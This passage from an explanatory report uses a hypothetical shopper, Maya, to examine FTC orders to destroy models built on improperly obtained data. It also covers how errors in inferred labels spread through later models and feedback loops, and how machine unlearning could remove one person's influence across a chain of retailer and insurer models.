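| Avast, 2024 | Web browsing histories, collected through antivirus software and browser extensions | Products or algorithms that its subsidiary Jumpshot derived from them |

The WW case involved children as young as eight. It was the first in which the FTC enforced the children's online privacy law by requiring companies to destroy models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *FTC Requires Algorithmic Disgorgement as a COPPA Remedy for First Time*. WW and Kurbo had 90 days to do so, the same deadline Everalbum had.

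The wording of the Rite Aid order, which the law firm Mintz (2024) quotes, is the most useful for inferences because it includes derived data as well as models. An order with the same wording that covered the receipts behind Maya's label would also cover the label, the insurer's model and the scores, and probably the student model that the insurer trained on those scores. Under Everalbum's wording, the insurer could more easily argue that the student is not covered because it was developed from scores and not from the original data.

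An order of this kind binds the company that signed it, but other companies may hold copies. The FTC therefore required Rite Aid to direct third parties to delete the images and anything they had developed from them. The FTC alleged that Avast had sold browsing data to more than 100 buyers. The clause on derived products in the Avast order covers only Jumpshot's own products, so by itself it would not force a buyer to delete a model. Maya's insurer is like one of those buyers, so an order against the retailer would need a clause like Rite Aid's to affect the insurer.

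### Compliance with the orders

Companies show compliance mainly through sworn statements. According to the World Privacy Forum's *FTC agrees to make compliance report public in face recognition-related case*, the FTC agreed to publish Everalbum's compliance report, with redactions, after a request from a privacy research group. Everalbum renamed itself Paravision in September 2021, before it submitted the report. The report covers deletion in one sentence, which confirms that Paravision sent the FTC its sworn statements on time. The published text does not list the models the company deleted.

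Paravision adds that the face recognition it now sells was trained only on public datasets, photos of consenting employees, and images from suppliers who must obtain consent. It also describes its technology as among the highest-ranked in the United States. The order therefore did not end the company's face recognition business. Outsiders cannot tell how much the company lost, because the report does not compare the old and new models.

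According to AVG's *Information Regarding Avast’s Settlement with the FTC*, Avast closed Jumpshot in January 2020, more than four years before the settlement. Those products were therefore already off the market when the FTC issued its order.

### A more reluctant FTC

The FTC has become less keen on the remedy since the change of administration in January 2025. That month, the president ordered agencies to review rules that conflicted with a new policy of removing barriers to AI (DiResta, 2026, *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation*). The FTC later cancelled its 2024 order against Rytr, which sells an AI writing tool. Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation* reads this as a sign that the agency will want evidence of consumer harm before bringing similar cases.

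In March 2026 FTC commissioner Mark Meador described deleting data and algorithms as "the more extreme measures", according to Law360's *US FTC could be headed away from data deletion remedies*. Meador ruled out no remedy but said a remedy has to solve the problem. On the same day the FTC announced a settlement in which the dating companies OkCupid and Match agreed to stop allegedly deceptive data practices.

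The FTC still orders companies to delete records. In June 2026 it told an education technology company to delete unnecessary data after a breach exposed information about more than 10.1 million students. Mealey's *FTC Orders Education Tech Company To Strengthen Security After Student Data Breach* (2026) lists duties about data retention and security, but none about models.

The FTC also decides whether to open the investigation that leads to an order. The FTC Act gives individuals no right to sue, so Maya could report the insurer but could not demand an order.

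### Removing the gain without destroying too much

The argument for destroying a model is that a company should not keep what it gained by misusing data. By the time a regulator acts, the company has usually finished training, so it loses little by deleting the photos or labels. The World Privacy Forum argued in the Everalbum case that letting a company keep the model is much like letting it keep the proceeds of its misconduct. Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, pointed out that an earlier settlement had let Facebook keep its face recognition technology. The FTC also had little else to take from Everalbum, and in its reply to comments on the case it urged Congress to let it fine companies for a first offence.

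The objection to destroying any model built "in whole or in part" from improper data is that the rule treats one improper record like a million. The law firm Skadden (2021) asked whether a company should have to delete a model that does not itself contain the data. Destroying such a model also wastes what it learned from people who did consent, and other customers may depend on it.

The effect of retraining the insurer's model depends on whose data are removed. When labelled customers are rare, the random error in the weights shrinks roughly with the square root of their number. The insurer has 6,000 of them, so retraining without Maya multiplies the error by √(6,000/5,999), an increase of less than 0.01%. If 300 of the 6,000 ask for removal, the error grows by about 2.6%. The insurer would barely notice either change, so retraining after individual requests removes almost none of its gain.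 Destroying the model because of Maya's row alone would be far out of proportion to that row's effect.

But if the retailer never obtained valid consent, the breach covers all 6,000 labels. The insurer has no other data from which to learn who is pregnant, so its gain comes from the list as a whole, and retraining without the list amounts to destroying the model. An order to destroy the model would fit the breach well. It would also cost the insurer far less than a similar order would cost the developer of a large language model, where the improper records might be a tiny share of the training data and a new training run could be extremely expensive. In that case, a fine based on the developer's gain might be fairer, if the regulator has the power to impose one.

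Even when destroying a model is the right remedy, it does not undo all of the model's effects. The insurer keeps the premiums from customers the model identified, and its staff still know that a question about adding someone to a policy is a good clue to a pregnancy.

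## How errors in inferred labels pass to later models

The insurer trained its model on 6,000 labels that the retailer had guessed and nobody had checked. If many were wrong, the model still carries the retailer's mistakes after Maya opts out. The harm depends on how common the mistakes are and whether they fall at random or cluster among certain kinds of people.

### Tests of broker labels

Acxiom's chief privacy officer, Jordan Abbott, told The Record that the company's inferences are "informed guesses". Brokers rarely publish how often such guesses are right, so outsiders have had to test them.

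Neumann, Tucker and Whitfield (2019) ran the best-known test in *How Effective Is Third-Party Consumer Profiling And Audience Delivery?* They matched brokers' profiles of web users to members of a survey panel who had stated their own age, gender and interests, then counted how many people fitted the labels they had been given. The table compares the average share who fitted a label, across brokers, with the share an advertiser would reach by choosing people at random.

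| Label | People who fitted the label | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|
| Man | 42.3% | about 50% |
| Man aged 25–54 | 24.4% | 26.5% |
| Aged 18–24 | 10.7% | about 10% |
| Aged 25–34 | 25.7% | about 18% |
| Aged 35–44 | 32.0% | about 18% |
| Interested in travel | 72.8% | 56% |
| Interested in sports | 87.4% | 67% |
| Interested in fitness | 82.1% | 48% |

The result for gender is worse than a coin toss, but the random share describes the general population, so if the panel had more women than men, the brokers did somewhat better than the table suggests. Some errors came from shared devices. The "man" label was right for 51.4% of people in households without children and 37.2% in households with them. Maya's retailer would have the same problem with a family that shares one loyalty card.

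In a separate test from 2016, the team asked six advertising platforms to show a charity's advertisement to men aged 25 to 54. The platforms could choose which data and websites to use. On average, 59% of the views came from men in that age group, with a range of 40% to 72% across platforms.

These tests used browser cookies, which advertisers now rely on less, but later audits of other data also found errors. Kaplan, Mislove and Sapiezynski (2022), in *Measuring Biases in a Data Broker's Coverage*, examined the records that the broker Experian held on adults in North Carolina. Experian was less likely to have records on young people, ethnic minorities and people in poorer areas, and the details it did have on them were more likely to be wrong.

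Neumann and Tucker later studied why accuracy varies. Differences between brokers explained almost none of the variation, according to Northeastern University, and people with lower incomes left less of a digital trail. *MIT professor sheds light on how data deserts, inaccuracy, and inequality skew digital profiles*, from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, reports that more expensive data were no more accurate. An insurer therefore could not have avoided bad labels simply by paying more.

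The closest result to Maya's case comes from advertising. *Nearly 70% of 'parents' targeted by ads don't have kids* (Arthur, 2025) describes an industry report with that finding. MediaPost's *why advertisers miss the target* covers research by the advertising company Adlook, in which fewer than 20% of the people targeted as women aged 18 to 24 fitted that description and 43% were men. Adlook sells an alternative to this kind of targeting, so it had an interest in the result.

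Maya's retailer has one advantage over a broker because it uses its own purchase records. The insurer gave up that advantage when it bought the label. Neumann and Tucker, in *Is first- or third-party audience data more effective for reaching the ‘right’ customers?*, found that a company's own demographic data identified business technology buyers better than purchased segments did.

### Tests of language models

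Language models can guess personal attributes without special training. Chen, Tag and colleagues (2025), in *When Ads Become Profiles*, gave Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash the advertisements that 891 Australian Facebook users had seen, about 435,000 views in total. The team could check each guess against a questionnaire the users had filled in about themselves.

| Attribute | Model's guess right | Always guessing the most common answer in the census |
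|---|---|---|
| Gender | 74.9% | 36.5% |
| Age, in seven bands | 41.2% | 20.8% |
| Employment | 62.0% | 56.7% |
| Income, in twelve bands | 9.1% | 9.3% |

The model could not usefully predict exact income, although its wrong guesses were closer to the truth than random ones. On a smaller task with 100 browsing sessions, OpenAI's GPT-5 guessed gender correctly 76% of the time, while six human judges averaged 74%. Newer models may do better, but advertisements contain limited information about someone's salary.

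Some tests overstate accuracy because their answer keys are guesses. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), which reports that six leading models misjudged writers' ages, points out that related studies used text whose demographic labels came from the writers themselves or from another model. When a model supplied the labels, a high score shows only that two models agree. The 2026 study instead used writers whose ages were on record and whose style did not fit the stereotype for their age.

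Measured accuracy also depends on who is in the test. Researchers, lenders and regulators in the United States often guess race with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines how common a surname is in each racial group with the racial make-up of the person's neighbourhood. BISG was right for about 85% of voters in Florida, according to *STRATA* (2025). *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (Dasanaike, 2026) tested it on 10,000 Florida voters, with equal numbers of White, Black, Hispanic and Asian people, and found that it was right for only 68%. BISG correctly identified 87% of White voters but 49% of Black voters, so its average fell when the sample had fewer White voters. Gemini 3 Flash, which also saw first names, was right for 84% of voters overall and 82% of Black voters.

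### Why most of the retailer's labels could be wrong

The mix of people matters most when a label describes something rare. Suppose 2,000 of every 100,000 customers at Maya's retailer are expecting a baby. The model correctly flags 80% of them and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else.

| | Expecting | Not expecting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,600 | 4,900 | 6,500 |
| Not flagged | 400 | 93,100 | 93,500 |
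| Total | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |

Only 1,600 of the 6,500 flagged customers, or about 25%, are expecting. The model still classifies about 94.7% of all customers correctly, because most are not expecting and it usually doesn't flag them. A model that never flagged anyone would be correct for about 98% of customers but worthless to the retailer.

Maya's score of 0.87 can be misleading for the same reason. If the retailer trained its model on equal numbers of registry customers and other customers, a score of 0.87 means odds of 0.87 to 0.13, or about 6.7 to 1, that a person in that artificial group is expecting. Among real customers, 49 people are not expecting for every one who is, so the odds fall to 6.7 to 49. That gives Maya about a 12% chance of expecting a baby.

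If the labels are equally accurate among the customers the insurer matched, about 4,500 of its 6,000 labels are wrong.

### How errors build up along a chain

Suppose companies pass a yes-or-no label from one model to the next, and each model flips it by mistake with probability *e*. Let *q*ₙ be the chance that the label is wrong after *n* steps. A label can be wrong after the next step in two ways. It was right and the model flipped it, or it was wrong and the model left it alone:

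*q*ₙ₊₁ = (1 − *q*ₙ)*e* + *q*ₙ(1 − *e*)

Rearranging gives 1 − 2*q*ₙ₊₁ = (1 − 2*e*)(1 − 2*q*ₙ). Each step therefore multiplies the quantity 1 − 2*q* by the same factor. The label starts out true, so *q*₀ = 0 and

*q*ₙ = (1 − (1 − 2*e*)ⁿ) / 2

With *e* = 10%, the chance of a wrong label grows as follows:

| Steps | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the label is wrong | 10% | 18% | 24% | 34% | 45% |

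The chance of a wrong label after five steps is 34%, not 50%, because a later mistake sometimes reverses an earlier one. After many steps the chance approaches 50%, the point at which the label carries no information.

The share of correct flags falls faster when a label is rare. Suppose a second company copies the retailer's labels with a model that keeps 80% of the flags and adds new ones to 5% of the unflagged customers. It keeps 5,200 of the 6,500 flags, 1,280 of them correct, and adds 4,675 more, of which only 20 are correct. Of the 9,875 people on the second list, 1,300 are expecting a baby. One copy has cut the share of correct flags from 25% to 13%.

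The formula assumes that each model's mistakes are unrelated to earlier models' mistakes, and that each company sees only the previous label. Few real chains meet these assumptions. The insurer, for example, trains its model on many labels combined with its own data, so some of the retailer's mistakes can cancel out.

### Random errors can cancel out

Let *p* be the true share of expectant parents among customers with a given age, postcode and set of questions to the insurer. If the retailer's model catches 80% of expectant parents in every such group and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else, the share with the label is

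0.80*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*) = 0.05 + 0.75*p*

In a group with no expectant parents, 5% of people are labelled as expectant parents. The figure is 6.5% in a group where the true share is 2%, and 12.5% where it is 10%. These shares are wrong, but they rank the groups in the right order. Given enough data, an insurer that only wants to contact the tenth of its customers most likely to be expectant parents would choose the same people as it would with perfect labels.

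The same holds for a model that gives yes-or-no answers. Suppose the true answer is yes for a share *p* of people with the same features. If labels are flipped at random with probability *e*, the share labelled yes is *e* + (1 − 2*e*)*p*. As long as *e* is below one half, this is above one half exactly when *p* is. The best possible classifier is therefore the same with noisy labels as with clean ones, even though many of the noisy labels are wrong.

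Noise in the labels shrinks differences between groups to three quarters of their true size, and the false flags make each group's share harder to measure. When about 2% of customers are expecting, the insurer therefore needs roughly five and a half times as many customers to detect a small difference between two groups as reliably as it could with accurate labels.

A student model can therefore be more accurate than the labels it learned from. It can still be wrong about Maya, because the label errors cancel out only on average across her group.

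### Later models copy systematic errors

The errors cancel out only if the retailer makes them at the same rate in every group. Suppose it wrongly flags older customers at a higher rate, because grandparents-to-be often buy maternity pillows and ginger tea for their daughters. No customers aged 55 to 64 are expecting, but the retailer's model flags 12% of them. Among customers aged 25 to 34, 6% are expecting, and at the usual error rates the model flags 9.5%. The insurer's model therefore learns that the older group is more likely to be expecting a baby. Training it on ten times as much data would only increase its statistical confidence in this false result.

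Errors in inferred labels can cancel out in an average but still distort comparisons between groups. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) gives an example in which a language model's guesses replace people's survey answers. Suppose the model guesses donations $2 too high for members of one party and $2 too low for everyone else, and the two groups are equally large. Its average guess is right, but its estimate of the difference between the groups is off by $4.

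The insurer would struggle to notice either kind of error because it can test its model only against the labels it bought. A model that reproduced every mistake in those labels would get a perfect score. Correcting Maya's label would remove one mistake out of 4,500 and leave the pattern in place.

### Race guessed from names and addresses

Few studies follow a real person's label from one company to the next, and the closest evidence is about guesses of people's race. Some US states ask voters for their race when they register, so researchers can compare the guesses with voters' own answers and see how the errors affect later calculations.

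*Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation* (Dasanaike, 2026) examined more than 38 million voters in six states. A version of BISG that adds first names correctly classified 64.8% of Asian men but 55.2% of Asian women, and 85.8% of Hispanic men but 79.0% of Hispanic women. Many women take their husband's surname, and if he belongs to another group, the method tends to predict his race instead of hers.

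North Carolina's old voter files provided a test of this explanation because they record women's previous surnames. Among Hispanic women living with a man of another race who shared their surname, the method correctly classified 10.9% using the current surname and 50.6% using the earlier one. Among Asian women in the same situation, the figure rose from 13.5% to 40.1%. For women whose partner belonged to the same group, using the earlier surname did not improve accuracy, so the married surname caused much of the error.

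These errors also distort estimates about the group, because the misclassified women differ politically from other women of their race. Dasanaike derives the size of the distortion for an estimate that weights each woman by her probability of belonging to the group:

bias = δ × *m*(1 − *m*)(*c* − *b*) / (*mb* + (1 − *m*)*c*)

Here *m* is the share of the group's women who have the surname of a husband of another race. The method gives these women an average probability *b* of belonging to their own group, and the other women a probability *c*. The two sets of women differ by δ in the outcome, such as support for a party. Among Asian women *m* is 13.1%. If *b* were 0.15, *c* 0.65 and δ 10 percentage points, the estimate for Asian women would be off by about one point. The bias would disappear if no woman in the group had such a surname, if the method gave both sets the same probability, or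 if the two sets did not differ politically.

A one-point error can matter when the quantity being estimated is small. BIRDiE, a standard correction for guessed race, assumes that surname is unrelated to the outcome once race and place are known. Married surnames break that assumption, so BIRDiE nearly doubled the estimated gap between Asian men and women in party support. When Dasanaike used corrected surnames to repeat a published study of voter turnout, the estimated gender gap among Asian voters more than tripled.

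In a second study, *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research*, Dasanaike (2026) had a language model label a sample of voters by race and then trained a small classifier on those labels. In Florida, the classifier's stated probabilities differed from its actual success rate by an average of 0.03, compared with 0.16 for GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. The classifier also came close to BISG in accuracy without any human labels, so on these measures it lost little by learning from another model's labels.

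The classifier did worse when the study used it to estimate differences between racial groups. The ranges computed from its probabilities contained the true gap in only five of twelve cases for turnout and neighbourhood income, and in none of six for party registration. The ranges allowed for random error but not systematic error. BIRDiE could correct some of the error. When applied to a version of the classifier that used only names, it estimated the party gaps more accurately than any other method, though it overcorrected BISG's estimates for outcomes tied to where people live.

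Changing the first model can also change the pattern of errors. BISG is more likely to label Black and Hispanic voters as White if they live in richer neighbourhoods. Using a language model instead nearly halved this tendency for Black voters in three states, but did not reduce it for Hispanic voters. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) argues that picking a language model to label data also means picking its errors, even when rival models have similar scores.

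### Wrong conclusions from good-looking labels

Errors can also make a real difference look smaller. Suppose 30% of expectant parents accept an offer of life cover, compared with 2% of other customers. Using the retailer's labels, the insurer finds that 8.9% of flagged customers accept and 2.1% of the rest do. The true gap is 28 points, but the insurer measures less than 7 because three quarters of the flagged customers are not expecting. *ℓBISG* (2026) proves a similar result for race, showing that putting each person in a single category shrinks the measured gap between groups in proportion to the error rate, provided that the outcome does not depend on the person's name in some other way.

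Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often label errors change a conclusion. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 language models, producing 13 million labels, then tested 2,361 hypotheses with the models' labels and with human ones. The best models led to a wrong conclusion for about 31% of the hypotheses, and small models for about half. Missed effects were more common than false ones. Careful wording of the instructions accounted for less than 1% of the explained variation in the risk of a wrong conclusion.

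Newer models make fewer mistakes, but *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) warns that errors can bias later analysis even when more than 90% of the labels are right. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) found that language models labelling online comments for toxicity created a false pattern in which conversations escalate after someone writes "you". The pattern appeared on every forum tested. Comparing the models' labels with human ones did not reveal the pattern, which remained after correction for the measured error rates.

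Checking a sample by hand can help, but when the label is rare, a random sample contains few of the important mistakes. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) shows that missed cases distort an estimated effect more than false alarms do, because each missed case is counted in the comparison group instead of its own. In one of its examples, 13% of postings had the feature of interest and the model missed 55% of those, so a random sample of 250 contained only about 18 misses. If Maya's retailer checked 250 customers at random, it could expect to find five expectant parents, only one of whom its model had missed. It would learn much more by checking a larger share of the customers most likely to be misclassified.

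These studies treat the labels as a fixed dataset. But companies use labels to decide what to do next, and those decisions affect the data they collect.

### Feedback from a model's own decisions

Suppose the retailer sends pram vouchers to the 6,500 customers it flagged and treats everyone who redeems one as a confirmed case when it trains its next model. The 400 expectant parents it missed get no voucher and cannot become confirmed cases, so the next model learns only from people like those the first model could already find.

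Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, worked out the mathematics of such a loop for software that tells police where to patrol. Their model has one officer, two areas and an urn with red balls for area A and black balls for area B:

1. Each morning, someone draws a ball at random, and the officer patrols the area of that colour.
2. The ball goes back in the urn.
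3. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of the same colour goes in.

If the two areas have equal crime rates, the share of patrols settles at a random level that depends on the balls in the urn at the start, so the system never learns that the rates are equal. If the rates are 10% in A and 11% in B, area B eventually gets all the patrols, although a fair division would be 48% for A and 52% for B. The small difference compounds because each crime found in B makes another visit to B more likely.

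The model assumes that the officer finds crime at its true rate in both areas, so the loop needs no prejudice to get started. Crimes that residents report themselves weaken it, because those reports arrive wherever the officer goes. The formula from Ensign and colleagues shows how much they help when residents also report crime at its true rate:

| Weight given to residents' reports | Area A's long-run share of patrols |
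|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 29% |
| 50% | 46% |
| 100% | 48% |

The baby registries at Maya's retailer are a similar source of independent data, since customers can set one up whether or not they received a voucher. The more weight the next model gives to registries, the less it repeats the first model's blind spots. Registries also miss some expectant parents, because not all of them set one up.

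The policing study is a theoretical model and does not measure what happened in any city. Later researchers studied feedback in trained neural networks.

### When feedback stays small

Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, asked when a bias grows as a model trains on its own labels. In each round of their experiments, the training set gains *m* examples labelled by people and *k* examples labelled by the current model, and the researchers train a new model on everything. Let δ be the largest gap that training creates between the bias in a model's answers and the bias in its training data. If δ does not grow as the dataset does, the total increase in bias never exceeds

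δ(*m* + *k*) / *m*

With 1,000 human labels and 4,000 model labels in each round, the limit is 5δ. A model that exaggerates by one percentage point could add at most five points, no matter how many rounds there are. For a model that exaggerates by 20 points, the limit is 100 points, which is the most a percentage could change anyway.

Their experiments covered both situations. In one, half the pictures showed dogs, and the share that the model labelled as dogs rose by only 0.8 percentage points after 90 rounds in which models supplied 80% of the labels. In the other, a model labelled the gender of people in photographs of activities such as cooking. Women made up 70% of the people in the chosen categories, but the first model already answered "female" 90% of the time. That share rose to 97% after 16 rounds, and was still 95% when humans supplied half the labels.

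The gap δ depends partly on how a model turns a probability into a label. Suppose a set of pictures gives no clue whether each person is a nurse or a doctor, and two thirds are nurses. A model that always gives the most likely answer calls everyone a nurse, and the next model learns that there are no doctors. A model that answers "nurse" at random two thirds of the time keeps the proportions right but labels only 56% of individuals correctly, compared with 67% for the first model. A dataset whose proportions stay stable can therefore contain more mistakes about individuals. The retailer's cut-off works like the first model, since it gives the same label to everyone above 0.80.

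In *Fairness Feedback Loops*, Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) trained each classifier on labels from the previous classifier and added images that earlier models had generated. On a dataset of celebrity faces, the combination cut accuracy by 15% and erased the minority group from the data. Choosing training examples so that every group was represented reduced the harm.

Both studies measured errors about people in pictures only as shares of a group. They did not track whether a particular person's wrong label carried over from one round to the next.

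### Model collapse

Systems that generate text or images face a related problem. A 2024 study by Shumailov and colleagues drew wide attention to model collapse. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) describes how successive models, each trained on the output of the one before, gradually lose information about the original data. Rare cases tend to disappear first. This lowers the quality of the output, but it is a different kind of failure from a false statement about an identifiable person.

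*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) replied that the early experiments had thrown away the original data after the first round. In its own experiments, keeping the real data and adding the synthetic data to them prevented collapse, but a model trained on the growing mixture can still perform worse than one trained only on real data. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) concludes that collapse is inevitable when models train only on synthetic data and that accumulating real data can reduce it. It adds that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause some collapse.

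Bias can grow while a standard measure of quality seems to improve. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) repeatedly trained a very small language model on biographies it had written. They then asked it to identify real people's occupations from human-written biographies, and measured how much its performance differed between men and women in the same job.

| | Before synthetic training | After five rounds, continuing the openings of real biographies | After five rounds, writing whole biographies from three examples |
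|---|---|---|---|
| Gender gap score (lower is better) | 13.2 | 19.4 | 13.5 |
| Occupations identified correctly | 80.1% | 77.4% | 71.7% |
| General knowledge test | 42.1 | 32.1 | 24.6 |

In both versions, the model got better at predicting its training text with each round, partly because the text had become more predictable. Developers often take this kind of improvement as a sign of progress. The version that wrote whole biographies ended with almost the same gender gap as at the start, although the gap had reached 18.8 in the second round. A company that looked only at the final gap would have missed that the model had become worse at the task for everyone.

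Keeping original data helps in both kinds of experiment, but deletion requests can remove it and, in California, may leave the inferred labels in place. Suppose a Californian retailer adds 1,000 registry answers and 4,000 of its own inferred labels in each round. If half of the registry customers have their answers deleted, the factor in Taori and Hashimoto's limit rises from 5 to 9. Those customers would be better protected, but the retailer's next model would rely more heavily on inferred labels about everyone else.

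## Removing one person's influence from a chain of models

When registry customers have their answers deleted, the retailer's next model is trained without them. Changing the models the retailer has already trained requires machine unlearning. Researchers have several workable methods for a single model, but far fewer for a case like Maya's, in which a second company trained its model on the first company's output.

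### Exact and approximate unlearning

Training software usually starts a neural network from random weights and reads the records in random order, so two runs on the same data end with different weights. Because training without Maya's records could produce many different sets of weights, definitions of unlearning compare probabilities rather than look for one exact set.

Call the training records *R* and Maya's record *m*. Unlearning is exact if, for every set *T* of possible models,

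P(unlearn(train(*R*), *m*) ∈ *T*) = P(train(*R* without *m*) ∈ *T*)

*T* might be all the models that give Maya a score above 0.80. If 2% of models trained without her record would do that, then 2% of the unlearned models must too. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) use a definition of this kind in *Machine Unlearning*. They point out that two different datasets can lead to the same weights, so a company cannot prove removal by showing its weights and has to show the procedure it followed instead.

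Approximate unlearning allows a small gap:

P(unlearn(train(*R*), *m*) ∈ *T*) ≤ e^ε · P(train(*R* without *m*) ∈ *T*) + δ

The same must hold with the two probabilities swapped. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the 2% in the example could rise to at most about 3.2%.

### Retraining and shards

The simplest exact method is to delete Maya's row and retrain from scratch. With a large neural network, deletion requests may arrive faster than the company can retrain.

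The insurer cannot remove Maya's influence just by subtracting what her row added, because her row also changed the adjustments for later customers. In the earlier example, one pass over her row raised three weights by 0.70η each. The software then used the raised weights to compute the probability for every customer after her, so their adjustments came out slightly different.

Bourtoule and colleagues limit how far one record's influence can spread. Their method, called SISA, has four steps:

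1. The company splits the records at random into shards and trains a separate model on each, with no exchange between them.
2. Within a shard, it adds the records slice by slice and saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, before each new slice.
3. To make a prediction, it runs all the shard models and takes a majority vote or averages their scores.
4. When Maya asks for removal, it finds her slice, returns to the checkpoint before it and retrains that one shard model from there.

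The other shard models never used her record, so the result is exact. With 20 shards and 50 slices, a single request could in the best case take 1/510 of the work of full retraining. The savings were much smaller when several requests arrived together:

| Training data | Requests | Speed-up over full retraining | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase (shopping records) | 8 | 4.63 times | Under 2 points |
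| SVHN (photos of house numbers) | 18 | 2.45 times | Under 2 points |
| ImageNet (photos in 1,000 categories) | 39 | 1.36 times | 19.45 points |

Eight random requests affect about seven of the 20 shards, which explains much of the difference. Warnecke, Pirch and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels*, calculate that changes to about 150 records are enough to affect all 20. Accuracy falls because each shard model is trained on only a fraction of the data. On ImageNet, the accuracy loss shrank to about two points when the shard models started from a model already trained on other data.

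### Correcting a label without retraining

Warnecke and colleagues offer a method that suits inferred labels better, because it can change one field of a record and keep the rest. It estimates how the finished weights would differ if the data had been different, then makes the whole change in one step:

new weights = old weights − *H*⁻¹ × (gradients of the corrected records − gradients of the original records)

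A record's gradient measures how the model's error on that record changes as each weight rises. *H* measures how strongly the training data as a whole constrain the weights. For logistic regression, the gradient is (*p* − *y*)*x*, where *p* is the model's probability, *y* the label and *x* the customer's features. Suppose the finished model gives Maya a probability of 0.30, and her label is 1.

- If the insurer corrects her label to 0, the difference in gradients is 0.30*x* − (0.30 − 1)*x* = *x*, so the weights move by −*H*⁻¹*x*.
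- If it removes her row, there is no corrected record. The difference is 0 − (0.30 − 1)*x* = 0.70*x*, so the weights move by −0.70*H*⁻¹*x*.

Correcting a false label changes the model more than deleting the label does, because the correction also adds evidence that a person with Maya's features was not expecting a baby.

The method is proven to achieve approximate unlearning only for models whose training has a single best solution, such as logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. The proof also requires the company to have added random noise during the original training to hide the small error the shortcut leaves, so an insurer that did not plan for deletion before training its model cannot claim the guarantee afterwards.

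Changing more features requires more noise, which lowers accuracy. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the best version stayed close to full retraining until about 60 features had changed, while other methods lost accuracy at 20 or fewer.

The proof does not cover neural networks, so Warnecke and colleagues could only test their updates on them. They planted a telephone number in the text of *Alice in Wonderland* and trained a small language model on it. Their updates made the number practically impossible to extract, while continuing to train on corrected text often left it recoverable. The team also flipped labels in a set of photographs. Its updates nearly restored the image model's accuracy after 2,500 flips but failed to do so after 10,000.

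### One deletion, 10,000 labels

So far Maya's receipts have been an input to the retailer's model, not part of its training data. Suppose now that the retailer rebuilds the model in April from 200,000 customers, split into ten shards, and that shard 4 includes Maya as an ordinary customer with no baby registry. The retailer averages the ten shard scores and keeps its cut-off of 0.80. It then labels 10,000 people, Maya among them, for a small insurer that trains its own model on the labels. To remove Maya's training record exactly, the two companies would have to do the following:

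1. The retailer deletes her row and retrains the shard 4 model.
2. It runs the new shard 4 model on all 10,000 people and recomputes their averages. It can reuse the other nine scores if it saved them.
3. It compares the old labels with the new ones. Shard 4 supplies a tenth of each average, so if its scores move by at most 0.05, the averages move by at most 0.005. Only people whose old average lay between 0.795 and 0.805 could then change label. Suppose 12 do.
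4. It sends the insurer the 12 changes, and the insurer retrains its model.
5. If the insurer has distilled that model into a smaller student, it scores the student's training customers again and retrains the student as well.

The second step requires all 10,000 people's receipts as they were when the retailer first scored each person. The retailer cannot recompute labels for anyone whose receipts have since been deleted.

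Sharding the insurer's model would save little retraining, because twelve changed labels spread at random over ten shards would affect about seven of them. If the retailer had sold scores instead of yes-or-no labels, nearly all 10,000 values would have changed slightly, and the insurer would have to retrain every shard.

Some of the 12 changes may have nothing to do with Maya's data. If the shard model starts from random weights, retraining it on identical data would also push a few borderline people across the cut-off. The retraining triggered by Maya's deletion request could therefore give a stranger the label "expecting a baby".

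Approximate methods shorten the work but loosen the guarantee. If the retailer updates shard 4 approximately with ε = 0.1, and the two companies fully recompute everything after it, the same ε covers the insurer's new model, because the new labels depend on Maya's record only through the updated shard. If the insurer also uses an approximate update with ε = 0.1, the total is 0.2. The insurer's update also has more to correct than the retailer's. In the bound that Warnecke and colleagues prove for changed features, the error grows with the square of the number of changed records, so the bound for 12 changes is 144 times the bound for one.

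### Maya's records and Maya's label

None of these steps removes the label about Maya. In shard 4 she was a customer who bought folic acid and a maternity pillow but had no registry, so her record made the model slightly less likely to flag people who shop like her. Removing her record reverses that effect, so if the retailer scored her again, she would be slightly more likely to get the label than before.

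| | Remove Maya's records as training data | Remove the label about Maya |
|---|---|---|
| Retailer's shard 4 | Retrained without her | Unchanged |
| Label about Maya | Recomputed, and probably the same | Deleted |
| Labels about the other 9,999 people | Recomputed, and a few change | Unchanged |
| Insurer's model | Retrained on the changed labels, with Maya's row still in the table | Retrained without her row |

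A person who wants both has to ask for both, and the retailer has to treat them as separate jobs. Deleting her label takes much less work, since only the insurer has to retrain, and only once.

### Keeping a teacher's influence apart

The same difficulty arises when a single company distils a large model (the teacher) into a small one (the student). Quan, Li and Montana (2025), in *Efficient Verified Machine Unlearning for Distillation*, explain that removing a record from the teacher normally forces the company to retrain the whole student, even if it trained both models in shards. This is because every part of the student has learned from labels that the whole teacher helped to make.

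Their remedy is to give each part of the student its own teachers. With ten teacher shards and five student parts, part 2 might learn only from teacher shards 3 and 4. The company splits part 2's data into two chunks. Shard 3 labels the first chunk alone, and shards 3 and 4 label the second together. If Maya's record was in shard 4, the company retrains shard 4 without it, relabels the second chunk, and resumes training part 2 from the checkpoint saved before that chunk. The other four parts stay as they are.

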